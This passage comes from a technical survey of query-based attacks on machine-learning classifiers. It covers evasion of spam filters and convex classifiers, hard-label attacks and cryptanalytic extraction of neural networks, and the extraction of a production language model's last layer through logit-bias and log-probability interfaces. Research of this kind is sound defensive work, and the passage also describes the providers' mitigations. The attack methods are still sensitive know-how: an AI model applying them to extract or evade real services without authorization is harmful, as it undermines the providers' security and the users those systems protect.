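Lowd and Meek tested a faster version of this algorithm on two linear filters, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model. They trained both on 500,000 Hotmail messages that recipients had labelled by hand. The filters used almost 290,000 features, but the simulated attacker could change only words from one of three lists: 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common words in the training data, or 1,000 random words. They counted each added or obfuscated word as one change, and ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

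| Filter | Word list | Median words changed | Median cost ÷ minimal cost | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary words | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random words | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary words | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
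| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random words | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The worst evasion changed 1.5 times the minimum number of words, while the theory guarantees at most twice the minimum. A shorter word list cut the number of queries by about a factor of ten, but the attacker then had to change more words. The maximum entropy filter was easier to evade because it had more features with large weights, so a few changes had a large effect.

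However, a spammer would need many queries. At one test message per second, the median attack on the naive Bayes filter with the full dictionary would take three days, and the longest about 75 days. Lowd and Meek designed the algorithm to be easy to analyse, and they say an attacker with some knowledge of spam filtering could use far fewer queries.

The table also leaves out the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the attacker couldn't start the attack because it didn't find a sign witness for any feature. It failed to find one because it could swap only words in the body of the email. Lowd and Meek expect that a real attacker could usually avoid this problem by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of emails. They had also set both filters to flag 10% of legitimate mail in the test set, which is strict for a spam filter. A more lenient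 filter would be easier to evade.

### Rules that hide the cheapest evasion

Some nonlinear rules are also easy to evade. If a filter flags an email only when certain words are present and certain others are absent, an attacker with one flagged email can learn the whole rule in n queries by adding or removing one word at a time and noting which changes get the email through. If the filter instead uses secret lists of k words each, of the kind that Angluin's algorithm finds, the attacker can test every combination of k words without equivalence queries. With 1,000 words and two words per list, that takes 499,500 queries. For any fixed k, the number of queries is polynomial in the number of words.

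But Lowd and Meek also describe a simple Boolean formula for which no efficient search works. It labels exactly two inputs harmless. The attacker starts with one and can find the other, which is closer to the input it wants to use, only by guessing, as with Angluin's single secret string. Suppose there are 40 features, the known harmless input differs from the desired one in all 40, and the hidden one differs in 10. About 848 million inputs differ from the desired one in exactly 10 features, and the attacker may have to try nearly all of them. If these proportions stay the same as the number of features n increases, the number of candidates grows exponentially. The attacker can't even get within a factor of 3 of the minimum number of changes without finding the hidden input, because the known one requires four times as many.

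A more realistic classifier could also have a small region that it labels harmless but that an attacker couldn't find from its answers to other queries. Evasion can be efficient in every case only if some property of the classifier's shape rules out such regions.

### Convex regions

*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended Lowd and Meek's results to classifiers for which either the malicious inputs or the harmless ones form a convex region. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. With a linear classifier, both regions are convex. An anomaly detector that accepts any network traffic within a fixed distance of the average has a convex harmless region. A filter that flags an input only if it exceeds several linear thresholds at once has a convex malicious region.

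Suppose the malicious region is convex and the cost is the weighted sum that Lowd and Meek used. With two features, the inputs that cost at most C form a diamond around the desired input, and each corner changes just one feature. With D features, there are 2D corners. If all the corners are malicious, everything between them is malicious too, because the region is convex, so the minimal cost is at least C. If any corner is harmless, the minimal cost is at most C. The attacker therefore needs at most 2D queries to decide whether to try a larger or a smaller diamond next.

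In the earlier example, the attacker wants to send (3, 2). The known harmless input (0, 0) has a cost of 5, and the four corners at a cost of 1 are all malicious, so the minimal cost is between 1 and 5. The algorithm then tries a cost of √(1 × 5), or about 2.24, and finds that the corner (0.76, 2) is harmless. Three more rounds narrow the range to between 1.83 and 2.02. The attacker ends up near (1, 2), as before, but learns only that changing b by these amounts doesn't help, not the weight of b.

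Let L be the number of rounds needed to get within a factor 1 + ε of the minimal cost. The basic search takes at most 2DL queries. A refined version searches a few steps along one direction before it checks the others, which reduces the total to the order of L + √L · D. Suppose there are 1,000 features (D = 1,000), the minimal cost is between 1 and 100, and the attacker wants to get within 1% of it. Then L is 9, so the basic search takes at most 18,000 queries and the refined one about 14,000.

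Nelson and his coauthors also prove that no algorithm can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of D and L, which is 1,000 in this case. With fewer than D queries, all the inputs classified as malicious lie in a flat slice of the feature space. The malicious region might be barely thicker than that slice, except for a small area around the desired input, or it might be much larger. The classifier's answers fit both possibilities, but any input close enough to the desired one to be nearly optimal in the first case is still malicious in the second.

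The problem is harder if only the harmless region is convex, because a diamond may touch that region in the middle of a side while all its corners are malicious. The attacker then uses a method by Dimitris Bertsimas and Santosh Vempala. It takes a random walk through the harmless region, using queries to stay inside, and estimates the region's centre from the points it visits. It then cuts the region through the centre and keeps the part that could contain inputs closer to the attacker's original. With high probability, each cut removes at least about a third of the volume. The attack takes on the order of D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. This counts as efficient under the definition, but for 100 features D⁵ is ten billion, which is more emails than any attacker could send.

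### The choice of cost function

These bounds also depend on how the attacker measures the size of a change to an input. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) considers the straight-line distance between two inputs, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The inputs within a given distance then form a ball instead of a diamond. A ball has no corners, so the attacker has to query a huge number of directions before it can be sure that the classifier labels every input in the ball as malicious.

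They prove that if the malicious region is convex, getting within a factor 1 + ε of the minimal distance takes at least α^((D−2)/2) queries in the worst case, where D is the number of features and α = (1 + ε)²/((1 + ε)² − 1). Getting within a factor of 2 therefore takes at least 1.3 million queries with 100 features and more than two trillion with 200. If the harmless region is convex instead, the random-walk method still works for this kind of distance.

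The exponential bound is for the worst convex region, and many convex regions require fewer queries. In the linear example, an attacker who has measured both weights can calculate that the nearest harmless input to (3, 2) is (1.4, 1.2), at a distance of about 1.79. This calculation requires the weight of b, which the attacker didn't need when costs were simply added.

### Why evasion can be easier than extraction

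For convex regions, evasion can take far fewer queries than extraction. Nelson and his coauthors cite a result by Luis Rademacher and Navin Goyal that copying a general convex region can take a number of queries that is exponential in the number of features. Finding an evasion that changes the input only slightly takes a polynomial number if the size of the change is summed over the features.

At any point in the attack, many classifiers fit the answers the attacker has received. An attacker who wants a copy of the classifier has to keep querying until the remaining candidates agree almost everywhere. An evader can stop as soon as one input is nearly optimal under all of them, even if they disagree about most of the feature space. Nelson and colleagues say that the two tasks still take equally many queries for linear classifiers. They asked whether the same is true of any family between the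 linear classifiers and the full convex-inducing family.

However, an attacker's queries can make its intentions easier to infer. The search starts from the desired input and works outwards, so the queries are all variations on the message the attacker wants to send. Nelson and his coauthors acknowledge this, but they leave it out of the analysis because they want to know what the best possible attack could achieve.

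In 2010 they listed several further gaps in the theory. Outside the convex-inducing family, the only efficient method they knew of was Lowd and Meek's algorithm for linear classifiers with Boolean features. They thought that classifiers with several separate harmless regions would generally be impossible to search, because one of these regions could lie arbitrarily close to the desired input without the attacker ever finding it. An attacker might still succeed, though, by exploiting the classifier's structure. Stevens and Lowd studied one such structure in *On the hardness of evading combinations of linear classifiers* (2013).

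### If the defender can learn it, the attacker can copy it

In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) prove that an attacker can efficiently copy any classifier that a defender can efficiently learn from examples, whatever the shape of its regions.

The proof assumes that the defender has picked a classifier f from some class, using an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal member of the class for any source of examples. The attacker collects inputs from the same source, with f's labels instead of the true ones, and runs the same algorithm. Since f belongs to the class and matches these labels perfectly, the best possible error is zero. The attacker's copy therefore disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from that source, with probability at least 1 − δ. The attacker needs a number of examples that is polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ, but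 doesn't have to choose any of the inputs, so the known-example model is enough.

Vorobeychik and Li tested this on Enron email, using naive Bayes and support vector machine filters. The attacker trained the same kind of model on labels from the defender's filter. The results broadly matched the theory, and more closely for the support vector machines, which they attributed to the better learning algorithm. They also extended the theorem to defenders who switch between classifiers at random, though the attacker loses some accuracy.

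The theorem is consistent with the claim that general convex regions are hard to copy, because the class of all convex regions doesn't meet the theorem's condition. However any number of points on a circle are labelled, some convex region contains exactly the points labelled malicious, so the labels of some points put no constraint on the others. Neither the defender nor the attacker can therefore learn this class from every possible source with a fixed number of examples. A defender who uses a convex-inducing classifier in practice must have learned it from a narrower class, and the attacker can copy it by learning from that class too.

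Vorobeychik and Li go further and say that, for practical purposes, their result answers the question of which classifiers are easy to evade. This doesn't follow, because a classifier that is easy to approximate can still be hard to evade. For example, the theorem applies to the class of formulas that label exactly two inputs harmless, because a defender can learn this class efficiently, mainly by remembering which training inputs were harmless. But if the harmless input that the attacker would prefer almost never occurs in ordinary traffic, an accurate copy of the classifier will probably label it malicious, and so won't help the attacker find it.

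## What chosen queries achieve against neural networks

The guarantees for linear and convex-inducing classifiers don't extend to neural networks, which can divide the feature space into regions of almost any shape. Most of the evidence about querying neural networks comes from experiments in which researchers attack a particular network and count the queries. The count depends heavily on what the network returns for each query.

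### What each kind of answer is worth

Many image classifiers choose among ten or a thousand classes instead of two. The network computes a score for each class, called a logit, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and picks the most likely class as the label. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024) uses a common ranking of what a service might return. From most to least informative, the outputs are all the logits, all the probabilities, the probabilities of a few top classes, the top label with its probability, and the label alone, called the hard label.

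An attacker who sees scores can often solve equations instead of searching, as with the D + 1 queries that recover a linear model with D features. If the service uses logistic regression, a very common linear model, and returns a probability p instead of the score, the attacker can calculate the score as ln(p/(1 − p)). The earlier example with the score 2a + b − 4 would return probabilities of about 0.018, 0.119 and 0.047 for the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the formula converts back to −4, −2 and −3. Even if the service rounds the probabilities to two decimals, the attacker gets a score of 1.90a + 0.95b − 3.89, which is close enough that an evader using this copy only has to leave a small margin for error.

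Florian Tramèr and colleagues used such equations in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Their attack copied logistic regression models and decision trees from deployed services that returned high-precision confidence values with their labels, according to *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025).

Close to any one input, a neural network is usually approximately linear, so an attacker can estimate its gradient there, meaning how fast the score changes with each input number. The attacker queries an image, then changes one number slightly, queries again and compares the scores, repeating this for each number. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, so a full estimate takes 3,073 queries. The estimate is valid only near that image, so the attacker needs a new one after each sizeable change. Changing all the numbers at once in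 a few random directions takes fewer queries but gives a rougher estimate.

Hard labels give no such signal, because almost every small change to the input leaves the label unchanged. The attacker first has to find the boundary between two labels by repeated halving, as in Lowd and Meek's attack on linear classifiers. At the boundary, tiny steps do change the label, and the attacker can work out the boundary's tilt from which steps change it. A neural network's boundary changes direction from place to place, so the attacker has to measure the tilt repeatedly, whereas Lowd and Meek had to measure it only once.

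Whether the service shows any scores may matter more than how many it shows. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) finds that, for one type of network, the number of top scores shown does not significantly affect how much work extraction takes.

### Evading with surrogates, scores and labels

In research on images, evasion usually means changing a picture so that the network misclassifies it but a person would hardly notice the change. The attack is "targeted" if the attacker also chooses the wrong class. The attacker tries to keep the change small, often as measured by straight-line distance. For that measure, Nelson and colleagues proved that guaranteeing a nearly minimal change can take exponentially many queries. The attacks on neural networks lack this guarantee and only need to find a change that is small enough.

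*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, describes an attacker who trains a surrogate model on hard labels from the target. The attacker starts with a small set of labeled inputs and trains the surrogate on them. It then creates new inputs by moving the old ones in directions that change the surrogate's output quickly, has the target label them, and trains again. This uses its limited queries where the surrogate most needs correcting. Finally, it finds evasions on the surrogate, whose gradient it can compute exactly, and submits them to the target in a transfer attack.

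Papernot and his coauthors tried this on a neural network hosted by MetaMind and on models hosted by Amazon and Google, and the targets misclassified most of the altered images. These were commercial services, but the researchers had supplied the training data themselves. Transfer attacks can also work without queries if the attacker has another source of training data or a suitable model.

In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018), Andrew Ilyas and three colleagues queried the target model directly. They estimated its gradient from the scores it gave when they changed the image in random directions. For services that show only a few top classes, their attack starts from a picture of the class the attacker wants and gradually moves towards the original image, while keeping that class among those shown. They also designed a version for hard labels, which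 needed far more queries. They attacked both a standard image classifier and Google's Cloud Vision service, whose full list of classes they did not know.

Wieland Brendel, Jonas Rauber and Matthias Bethge (2018) designed an attack that uses only hard labels. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the network already labels wrongly, however different it looks from the original. It takes small random steps along the boundary and towards the original, keeping only those that leave the label wrong. They also tested it on two commercial recognition systems from Clarifai. The method needs no surrogate or gradient, but each query reveals only whether one random step was acceptable.

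In later attacks, the attacker chooses steps more carefully, and many of these attacks describe the problem in terms of rays. The attacker picks a direction from the original image and measures how far to go before the label changes. The best evasion lies in the direction where this distance is shortest. Measuring the distance exactly takes a binary search, and repeating that for every direction takes many queries. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a shortcut called the "sign trick", which in principle needs only one query to tell whether a slightly different direction is better. The attacker goes the same distance in the new direction and checks whether the label is still wrong. If it is, the boundary is usually closer that way.

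Ma and her coauthors combine the two approaches of 2017 and 2018 by using surrogate models to identify promising directions. They report needing fewer queries than 11 rival methods on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds momentum, so that the search tends to continue in directions that have worked before, and claims to outperform 13 rival methods. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses a first direction without using any queries. It reports good results on commercial services as well, particularly when few queries are allowed.

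These comparisons show that newer hard-label evasion methods keep reducing the number of queries needed. They don't show whether a particular service would answer enough queries. Counting queries also gives every query equal weight, although an attacker may lose its account over a flagged one.

### Extraction as cryptanalysis

A surrogate that is right about most ordinary inputs can be enough for evasion. Extraction in the stricter sense aims to reproduce the target's output on nearly every input, including its mistakes. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, call a copy g of a network f (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if

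Pr[|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

for an input x drawn from that set. In other words, the two outputs differ by more than ε on at most a fraction δ of inputs.

Carlini and his two coauthors argue that reaching this goal amounts to a chosen-plaintext attack on an unusual cipher. A network, like a block cipher, alternates linear steps with simple nonlinear ones, and its weights serve as the key. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen plaintexts. Nobody designs neural networks with that in mind, so the three researchers would find it "deeply surprising" if networks resisted such attacks.

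They also point out that the comparison fails on what counts as success. Telling outputs apart is enough to break a cipher but would be pointless against a network, where the attacker must recover the actual parameters. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, identify the difference that helps the attacker most. Designers build a cipher so that even the smallest change to a plaintext affects many of the nonlinear steps. A small enough change to a network's input usually stays within one linear piece of the network, so the attacker can study one piece at a time.

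### Critical points

The networks in this research consist of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant. It outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule known as ReLU. A critical point is an input at which some neuron's result is exactly zero, so the neuron switches on or off there. The network's output follows a straight line between critical points and bends at each one.

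Suppose a tiny network with two neurons has the output

3 · max(0, 2a + b − 4) + max(0, a + b + 5)

and the attacker sees this number for any a and b it chooses. It keeps b at 0 and raises a from 0. At first only the second neuron is on, and the output rises by 1 for each unit of a. From a = 2 the first neuron is on too, and the output rises by 7. The slope has changed by 6. If the attacker varies b around the same point, the slope changes from 1 to 4, a difference of 3. The neuron that switched therefore gives a twice as much weight as b. Since its sum is zero at (2, 0), the sum must be some multiple of 2a + b − 4.

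The size of this multiple doesn't matter, because larger weights going into a neuron can be offset by smaller weights coming out of it. But the sign matters, and one bend isn't enough to determine it. A neuron that computes max(0, 4 − 2a − b) would produce the same bend at the same place, but it would be on where the real neuron is off.

Once the attacker has the weights and signs of the first layer, it can calculate that layer's output and repeat the procedure on the second layer. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov extracted a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, trained to read handwritten digits, in about three million queries and under an hour. The copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 2⁻²⁵ on any input. But in general they had to find the signs by trying every combination in a layer, which would mean 2²⁵⁶ combinations for a layer of 256 neurons.

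In *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023), Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues removed the need for this search. The group, which included Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA, described the 2020 attack as resembling "a differential chosen plaintext attack", which compares the outputs of slightly different inputs. Their main new method, the "neuron wiggle", is a small change to the input that affects one neuron's sum more strongly than the others'. The change passes through that neuron to the output only if the neuron is on. Other neurons add noise, so the attacker repeats the test at many points, and about 200 were enough for most layers. On a network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1.2 million weights, the group found all the signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer.

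But they did not extract that whole network. The experiment recovered the signs and assumed that the attacker already had the rest of each neuron's parameters. Liu, Siproudhis and their coauthors report that the method for obtaining those parameters had failed in practice beyond the third layer. One cause was that bends produced by later layers could look like bends from the layer under attack. After correcting for this and other errors, Liu and colleagues extracted whole networks with eight hidden layers, but only eight neurons per layer. They recovered almost all the weights, and the copy had a relative error below 0.04% on 73% of the input space.

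The attacker's freedom to choose inputs is essential. Avrim Blum and Rivest proved that if someone else picks the inputs, it is NP-complete even to decide whether a network of three simple neurons fits the given answers. Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that an attacker who chooses the inputs is unlikely to face this obstacle. Angluin and Kharitonov's theorems about shallow networks still hold, but they concern the worst case and a learner that can query only strings of bits. An attacker who can submit any real number can get as close to a boundary as they like, which is impossible with bits.

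### Extracting a network from its labels

An attacker who sees only hard labels can't observe bends in the network's output, but can still find where neurons switch by following the boundary between two labels. This boundary is flat within each linear piece and usually changes direction where a neuron switches. The points where it turns therefore lie both on the boundary and at a critical point of some neuron. Ito and his coauthors call these intersection points.

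*Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) presented the first attack of this kind. It reports success on networks with up to 100,000 parameters, but according to Carlini, Chávez-Saab and their coauthors, the attack handled at most four hidden neurons and needed exponential time. Their attack takes polynomial time. To find a neuron's sign, it starts at an intersection point, moves along the decision boundary in both directions, and measures how soon a neuron in a later layer switches on or off. This tends to happen sooner on the side where the target neuron is on, because changes in the target neuron's output reach the later layers there.

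The tendency can be weak, so the attacker takes a vote over many points. If the correct side wins with probability ½ + d, the attacker needs about ln(1/α)/(2d²) points to keep the error rate at or below α. For a neuron whose correct side wins 55% of the time, an error rate of 1% requires just over 900 points.

They demonstrated the method on a network with 832 neurons and 935,370 parameters, the largest target in the hard-label work described here. They disclose several shortcuts. The demonstration assumed that the attacker had recovered all earlier layers perfectly, and it calculated the boundary's direction from the network's weights instead of measuring it with queries. It also left out the time needed to sort the intersection points by neuron, which they estimated at weeks without further optimization. The network's accuracy was only 52% on a ten-class task for which better designs exceed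 99%.

Ito and colleagues challenged the claim that the attack runs in polynomial time. An attacker can't find a critical point for a neuron that is on for practically every input. Canales-Martínez and colleagues had expected such neurons to be harmless, because their effect would blend into the next layer, and had found none in their trained networks. Ito and colleagues did find them in trained networks, more often at greater depth, and showed that ignoring even one causes errors in the next layer that extra data can't remove. Finding an input that switches the neuron off can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with depth. They instead leave the neuron unidentified and recover its combined effect from the layer after it.

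In September 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo reported in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* what they believe is the first complete extraction of trained deep networks from hard labels alone. Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues had added a complete extraction to their paper, but on an artificial network whose weights did not come from training. Ito, Miura and Todo's method replaces the walks along the boundary with calculations on points the attacker has already collected, so finding the signs takes no extra queries.

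Collecting the points still takes a very large number of queries. The attack used about 5.3 billion on the networks with four hidden layers of 16 neurons and about 106 billion on those with six layers. Each intersection takes roughly 265,000 queries because the attacker has to measure the boundary's direction on both sides of the bend in a space of 784 dimensions. At a thousand queries per second, the smaller attack would take two months and the larger more than three years.

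The copies gave the same label as the originals on at least 98.4% of test inputs, but those inputs were random noise, not pictures of digits or clothes like those the networks were trained on. The attack also skipped neurons that were active on less than 1% of noise inputs, and some of these might matter more for real pictures.

| Attack | Answers used | Target network | What the experiment recovered |
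|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020 | Exact output | 1 hidden layer of 128 neurons | Whole network, in 3 million queries |
| Canales-Martínez and colleagues, 2023 | Exact output | 8 hidden layers of 256 neurons | Signs only, with the other parameters given |
| Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2024 | Hard label | 4 hidden layers, 832 neurons in all | Each layer separately, with earlier layers given |
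| Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025 | Exact output | 8 hidden layers of 8 neurons | Almost all weights |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Hard label | 4 or 6 hidden layers of 16 neurons | All regularly active neurons, in 5.3 or 106 billion queries |

All these attackers know how many layers the network has and how many neurons are in each, although papers such as *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) try to avoid this requirement. The attackers can submit any numbers as input, and the network calculates with high precision, typically 64 bits. An ordinary image service doesn't accept arbitrary numbers, since a standard picture file has 256 brightness levels per colour and can't represent a change of a millionth. The results show that the mathematical structure of these networks doesn't protect their weights, but they are weak evidence that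 anyone could copy a commercial image classifier in this way.

### Part of a production language model

Language models are even further from these conditions. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) list four obstacles: the inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words), which can't change by a tiny amount; the models contain components other than ReLU layers; they are orders of magnitude larger; and they return numbers of limited precision. The researchers therefore attacked the last layer instead of the first.

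A language model's last step multiplies an internal list of h numbers by a fixed matrix W to produce a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The vocabulary is much larger than h, often tens of thousands of tokens compared with a few thousand numbers. Because W is fixed, every possible list of logits is a weighted sum of the same h lists. If h were 2 and the vocabulary had five tokens, the lists of logits for two different prompts would normally be linearly independent, but any third list would be a weighted sum of those two. An attacker who collects enough full lists of logits can therefore find h by counting how many are linearly independent.

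The same answers reveal W only up to an unknown h-by-h matrix G, so the attacker gets the product WG. On the open model GPT-2 Small, the attack gave a count of 757 dimensions instead of the official 768. The researchers found that this count was correct in a sense, because the model used only 757 dimensions.

No commercial service was known to show all the logits. OpenAI's showed the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. A large enough bias puts any token among the top five. The attacker can then compare that token's log probability with a reference token's and subtract the known bias to find the difference between their logits. Repeating this across the vocabulary recovered the logits at a rate of four tokens per query.

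Hiding the probabilities doesn't stop the attack if the attacker can still set token biases. The attacker can adjust a token's bias until that token just becomes the model's first choice, and the bias needed shows how far the token's logit was below the highest one. The best method of this kind took 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as when the probabilities are visible, and was somewhat less precise. An attacker who can also shift the threshold can therefore learn nearly as much from a hard label as from a score.

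With OpenAI's permission, the researchers ran the attack on five of its models. For two older models, ada and babbage, they found that h was 1,024 and 2,048, and they recovered the entire last layer for $4 and $12, using fewer than 20 million and 40 million queries. OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. For two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers found h but did not publish it, at OpenAI's request. They did not extract the last layer of those models, which they estimated would cost about $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other.

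This attack extracts only one layer of a deployed system. Carlini, Paleka and their coauthors say that learning this layer appears to have no immediate practical consequences and that they see no obvious way to extract earlier layers.

The researchers told the affected providers before publishing, and OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers' suggestions had included removing the bias feature and refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities, since combining them makes the attack about ten times cheaper. OpenAI had made a similar change in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining log-probabilities with an option that repeated the prompt, which had shown the probabilities for every token of the prompt in a single answer. Providers can therefore make extraction much more expensive by returning less information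 per query, without refusing chosen queries, although some customers lose features they use.

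## The argument for assuming that attackers can query

OpenAI and Google made extraction more expensive by returning less information per query, but they couldn't stop answering queries, because answers are what they sell. This is one reason to assume that an attacker can query a classifier. The full argument has four premises:

1. A system that serves the public also serves attackers, who use the same channel.
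2. A defender can't limit an attacker's access over the system's whole lifetime, because attackers open more accounts and copies of the model leak.
3. A classifier that withstands a stronger attacker also withstands a weaker one.
4. Defences that researchers tested only against weak attacks have repeatedly failed later.

If the first two premises are true, some attacker will probably be able to query the classifier. If the third is true, a defender loses no security by preparing for such an attacker, even if none appears. The fourth premise is a warning from experience.

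### Attackers among the customers

A spam filter has to accept mail from strangers, and a cloud service has to answer anyone who pays. The operator usually can't tell which senders or customers are attackers before they send anything. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2018), in *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, therefore count outsiders, including those with only incidental access, among the people who matter to a system's security.

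However, an attacker who can submit an input may not see its label. When a spammer sends an email, only the recipient sees which folder it lands in. The spammer can get around this by opening a mailbox with the recipient's provider and writing to himself. That gives him genuine membership queries if the provider uses one filter for every mailbox, but the answers are less reliable if the filter adapts to each user.

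Sometimes the operator accidentally reveals a classifier's outputs. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, describe how Proofpoint, an email security company, attached its model's outputs to the headers of the emails it scanned. Researchers at Silent Break Security sent the service many emails, collected the outputs, and trained a surrogate model on them, which they used to design emails that would evade the real detector.

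The first premise doesn't apply to systems that the public can't use. A 2023 paper about software that looks for improper access to hospital records assumes that the attacker is a nurse or doctor with full knowledge of the detection model. Eykholt and his coauthors criticise this paper. They ask how a nurse would get the model or its outputs, which the hospital's IT staff would presumably control, and how she would hide her queries.

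The attacker also needs to know which records other employees have opened. When the attacker had only 30% of a week's access log, the success rate for the requests that disguise the real one fell from 100% to 25%. Even 30% is nearly 25,000 entries, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 a week. An IT employee could get the whole log, but might also be able to bypass the detector.

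### Limits that may not last

A provider can limit the number of queries per account, but an attacker can open more accounts. Lowd and Meek's median attack on the naive Bayes filter with the full dictionary took 261,000 queries. At 1,000 queries a day per account, that would take almost nine months with one account but less than three days with 100. Monitoring each account separately has the same weakness. As Eykholt and colleagues point out, an attacker could send one suspicious query from each of many accounts, so the defender would have to compare queries across all users.

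A leaked copy of the model removes the limit, because attackers can query it on their own computers. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) notes that an insider could leak the model, or someone could recover it by reverse-engineering a device that runs it. Ordinary security failures can have the same result. Researchers at SpiderSilk found source code and credentials belonging to Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, on a misconfigured server. An attacker could have used them to download information about the company's models.

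There are two good objections to this premise. First, accounts cost money and leaks are preventable, so a defender can often make access expensive even if it can't rule it out. Second, the defender only needs to limit access to each classifier while that classifier is in use. If it replaces the classifier every month, the attacker has to collect enough answers within that month.

But replacing a classifier gives less protection than changing a cipher's key. A model retrained on similar data for the same task will make many of the same mistakes, and Papernot notes that attacks found on one model often succeed against another, so an old leak can stay useful to an attacker for a long time. The second premise is too strong if it means that every attacker will eventually have unlimited access, but a defender who relies on a query limit should be able to say how long the limit will last and what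 happens if it fails.

### Simulating a weaker attacker

The third premise has a proof. Consider an observer in the known-example model who sees m inputs, drawn independently from a source D, with the classifier's labels. D might be a company's incoming mail. The observer applies some method M to these examples, and M finds an evasion with probability p. An attacker in the chosen-query model can do equally well:

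1. It draws m inputs from D.
2. It submits each one and records the label.
3. It runs M on the m labelled inputs.
4. It outputs whatever M outputs.

The labelled inputs in step 3 have the same distribution as the observer's, so M again succeeds with probability p. So if no attacker with m queries can succeed with a probability above some bound, no observer with m examples can either. The attacker needs only slightly more computing time than the observer, because it must draw and submit the inputs. Angluin and Kharitonov's proof used the same technique.

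The proof has two main conditions. First, the attacker must be able to sample from D. A bank's customer can test payments from his own account but can't sample the payments of a million other customers, which a dishonest employee might see. The employee can't choose inputs, so neither attacker can imitate the other. Papernot and colleagues compare an insider who has a network intrusion detector's model with an eavesdropper who has only recordings of traffic. They call the attacker with more information strictly stronger, but this is true only if the insider can also get similar traffic.

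An approximate sample may be enough. Suppose the attacker draws m examples from a source D′ instead of D, and the two sources' probabilities for any set of inputs differ by at most τ. The attacker's chance of success is then within mτ of the observer's. With 1,000 examples and τ = 0.0001, the difference is at most 10 percentage points. With τ = 0.01, the bound is uninformative because mτ is greater than one, and two probabilities can never differ by more than one.

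Second, the labels the observer sees must be the classifier's own. Suppose the dishonest employee sees fraud investigators' verdicts instead. An investigator might later mark as fraudulent a payment that the classifier accepted, which makes it a false negative. A customer who submitted the same payment would learn only that the classifier accepted it, not the investigator's verdict.

The number of queries the proof allows must also match the number of examples an observer could have. A classifier that is secure against 1,000 queries may not be secure against an observer with a million examples. And if its security depends on closing the accounts of people who send flagged queries, the proof doesn't cover an observer, because an observer sends no queries and has no account to close.

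Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, generalise this kind of comparison. In their framework, one kind of access dominates another if an efficient algorithm can compute the second kind's output from the first's. Access to scores dominates access to hard labels, because the hard label is the class with the highest score. Access to the model's parameters dominates both. The order is only partial, because some kinds of access can't be computed from each other. They keep separate orderings for information about the model, the data, the training process and the defence, so the framework doesn't assume that an attacker who can query also has data like the defender's.

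### What does not follow

The proof shows that security against chosen queries implies security against known examples. But an attack that needs chosen queries is no evidence that an observer could succeed. In Rabin's simplified signature scheme, an attacker who chooses the messages to be signed learns the secret factors, while one who only watches signatures learns almost nothing. Lowd and Meek's attack on linear classifiers similarly depends on inputs very close to the boundary, and an observer might wait a long time for such inputs to appear in ordinary mail.

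Results on image classifiers show how much an attack's success rate can fall when the attacker has less access. Fenaux and Kerschbaum collected published success rates on undefended models trained on ImageNet. For four methods, they had results both for attackers who had the target's parameters and for attackers who had no access to the target and had to prepare the attack on other models.

| Method | Success with parameters | Success without access to the target |
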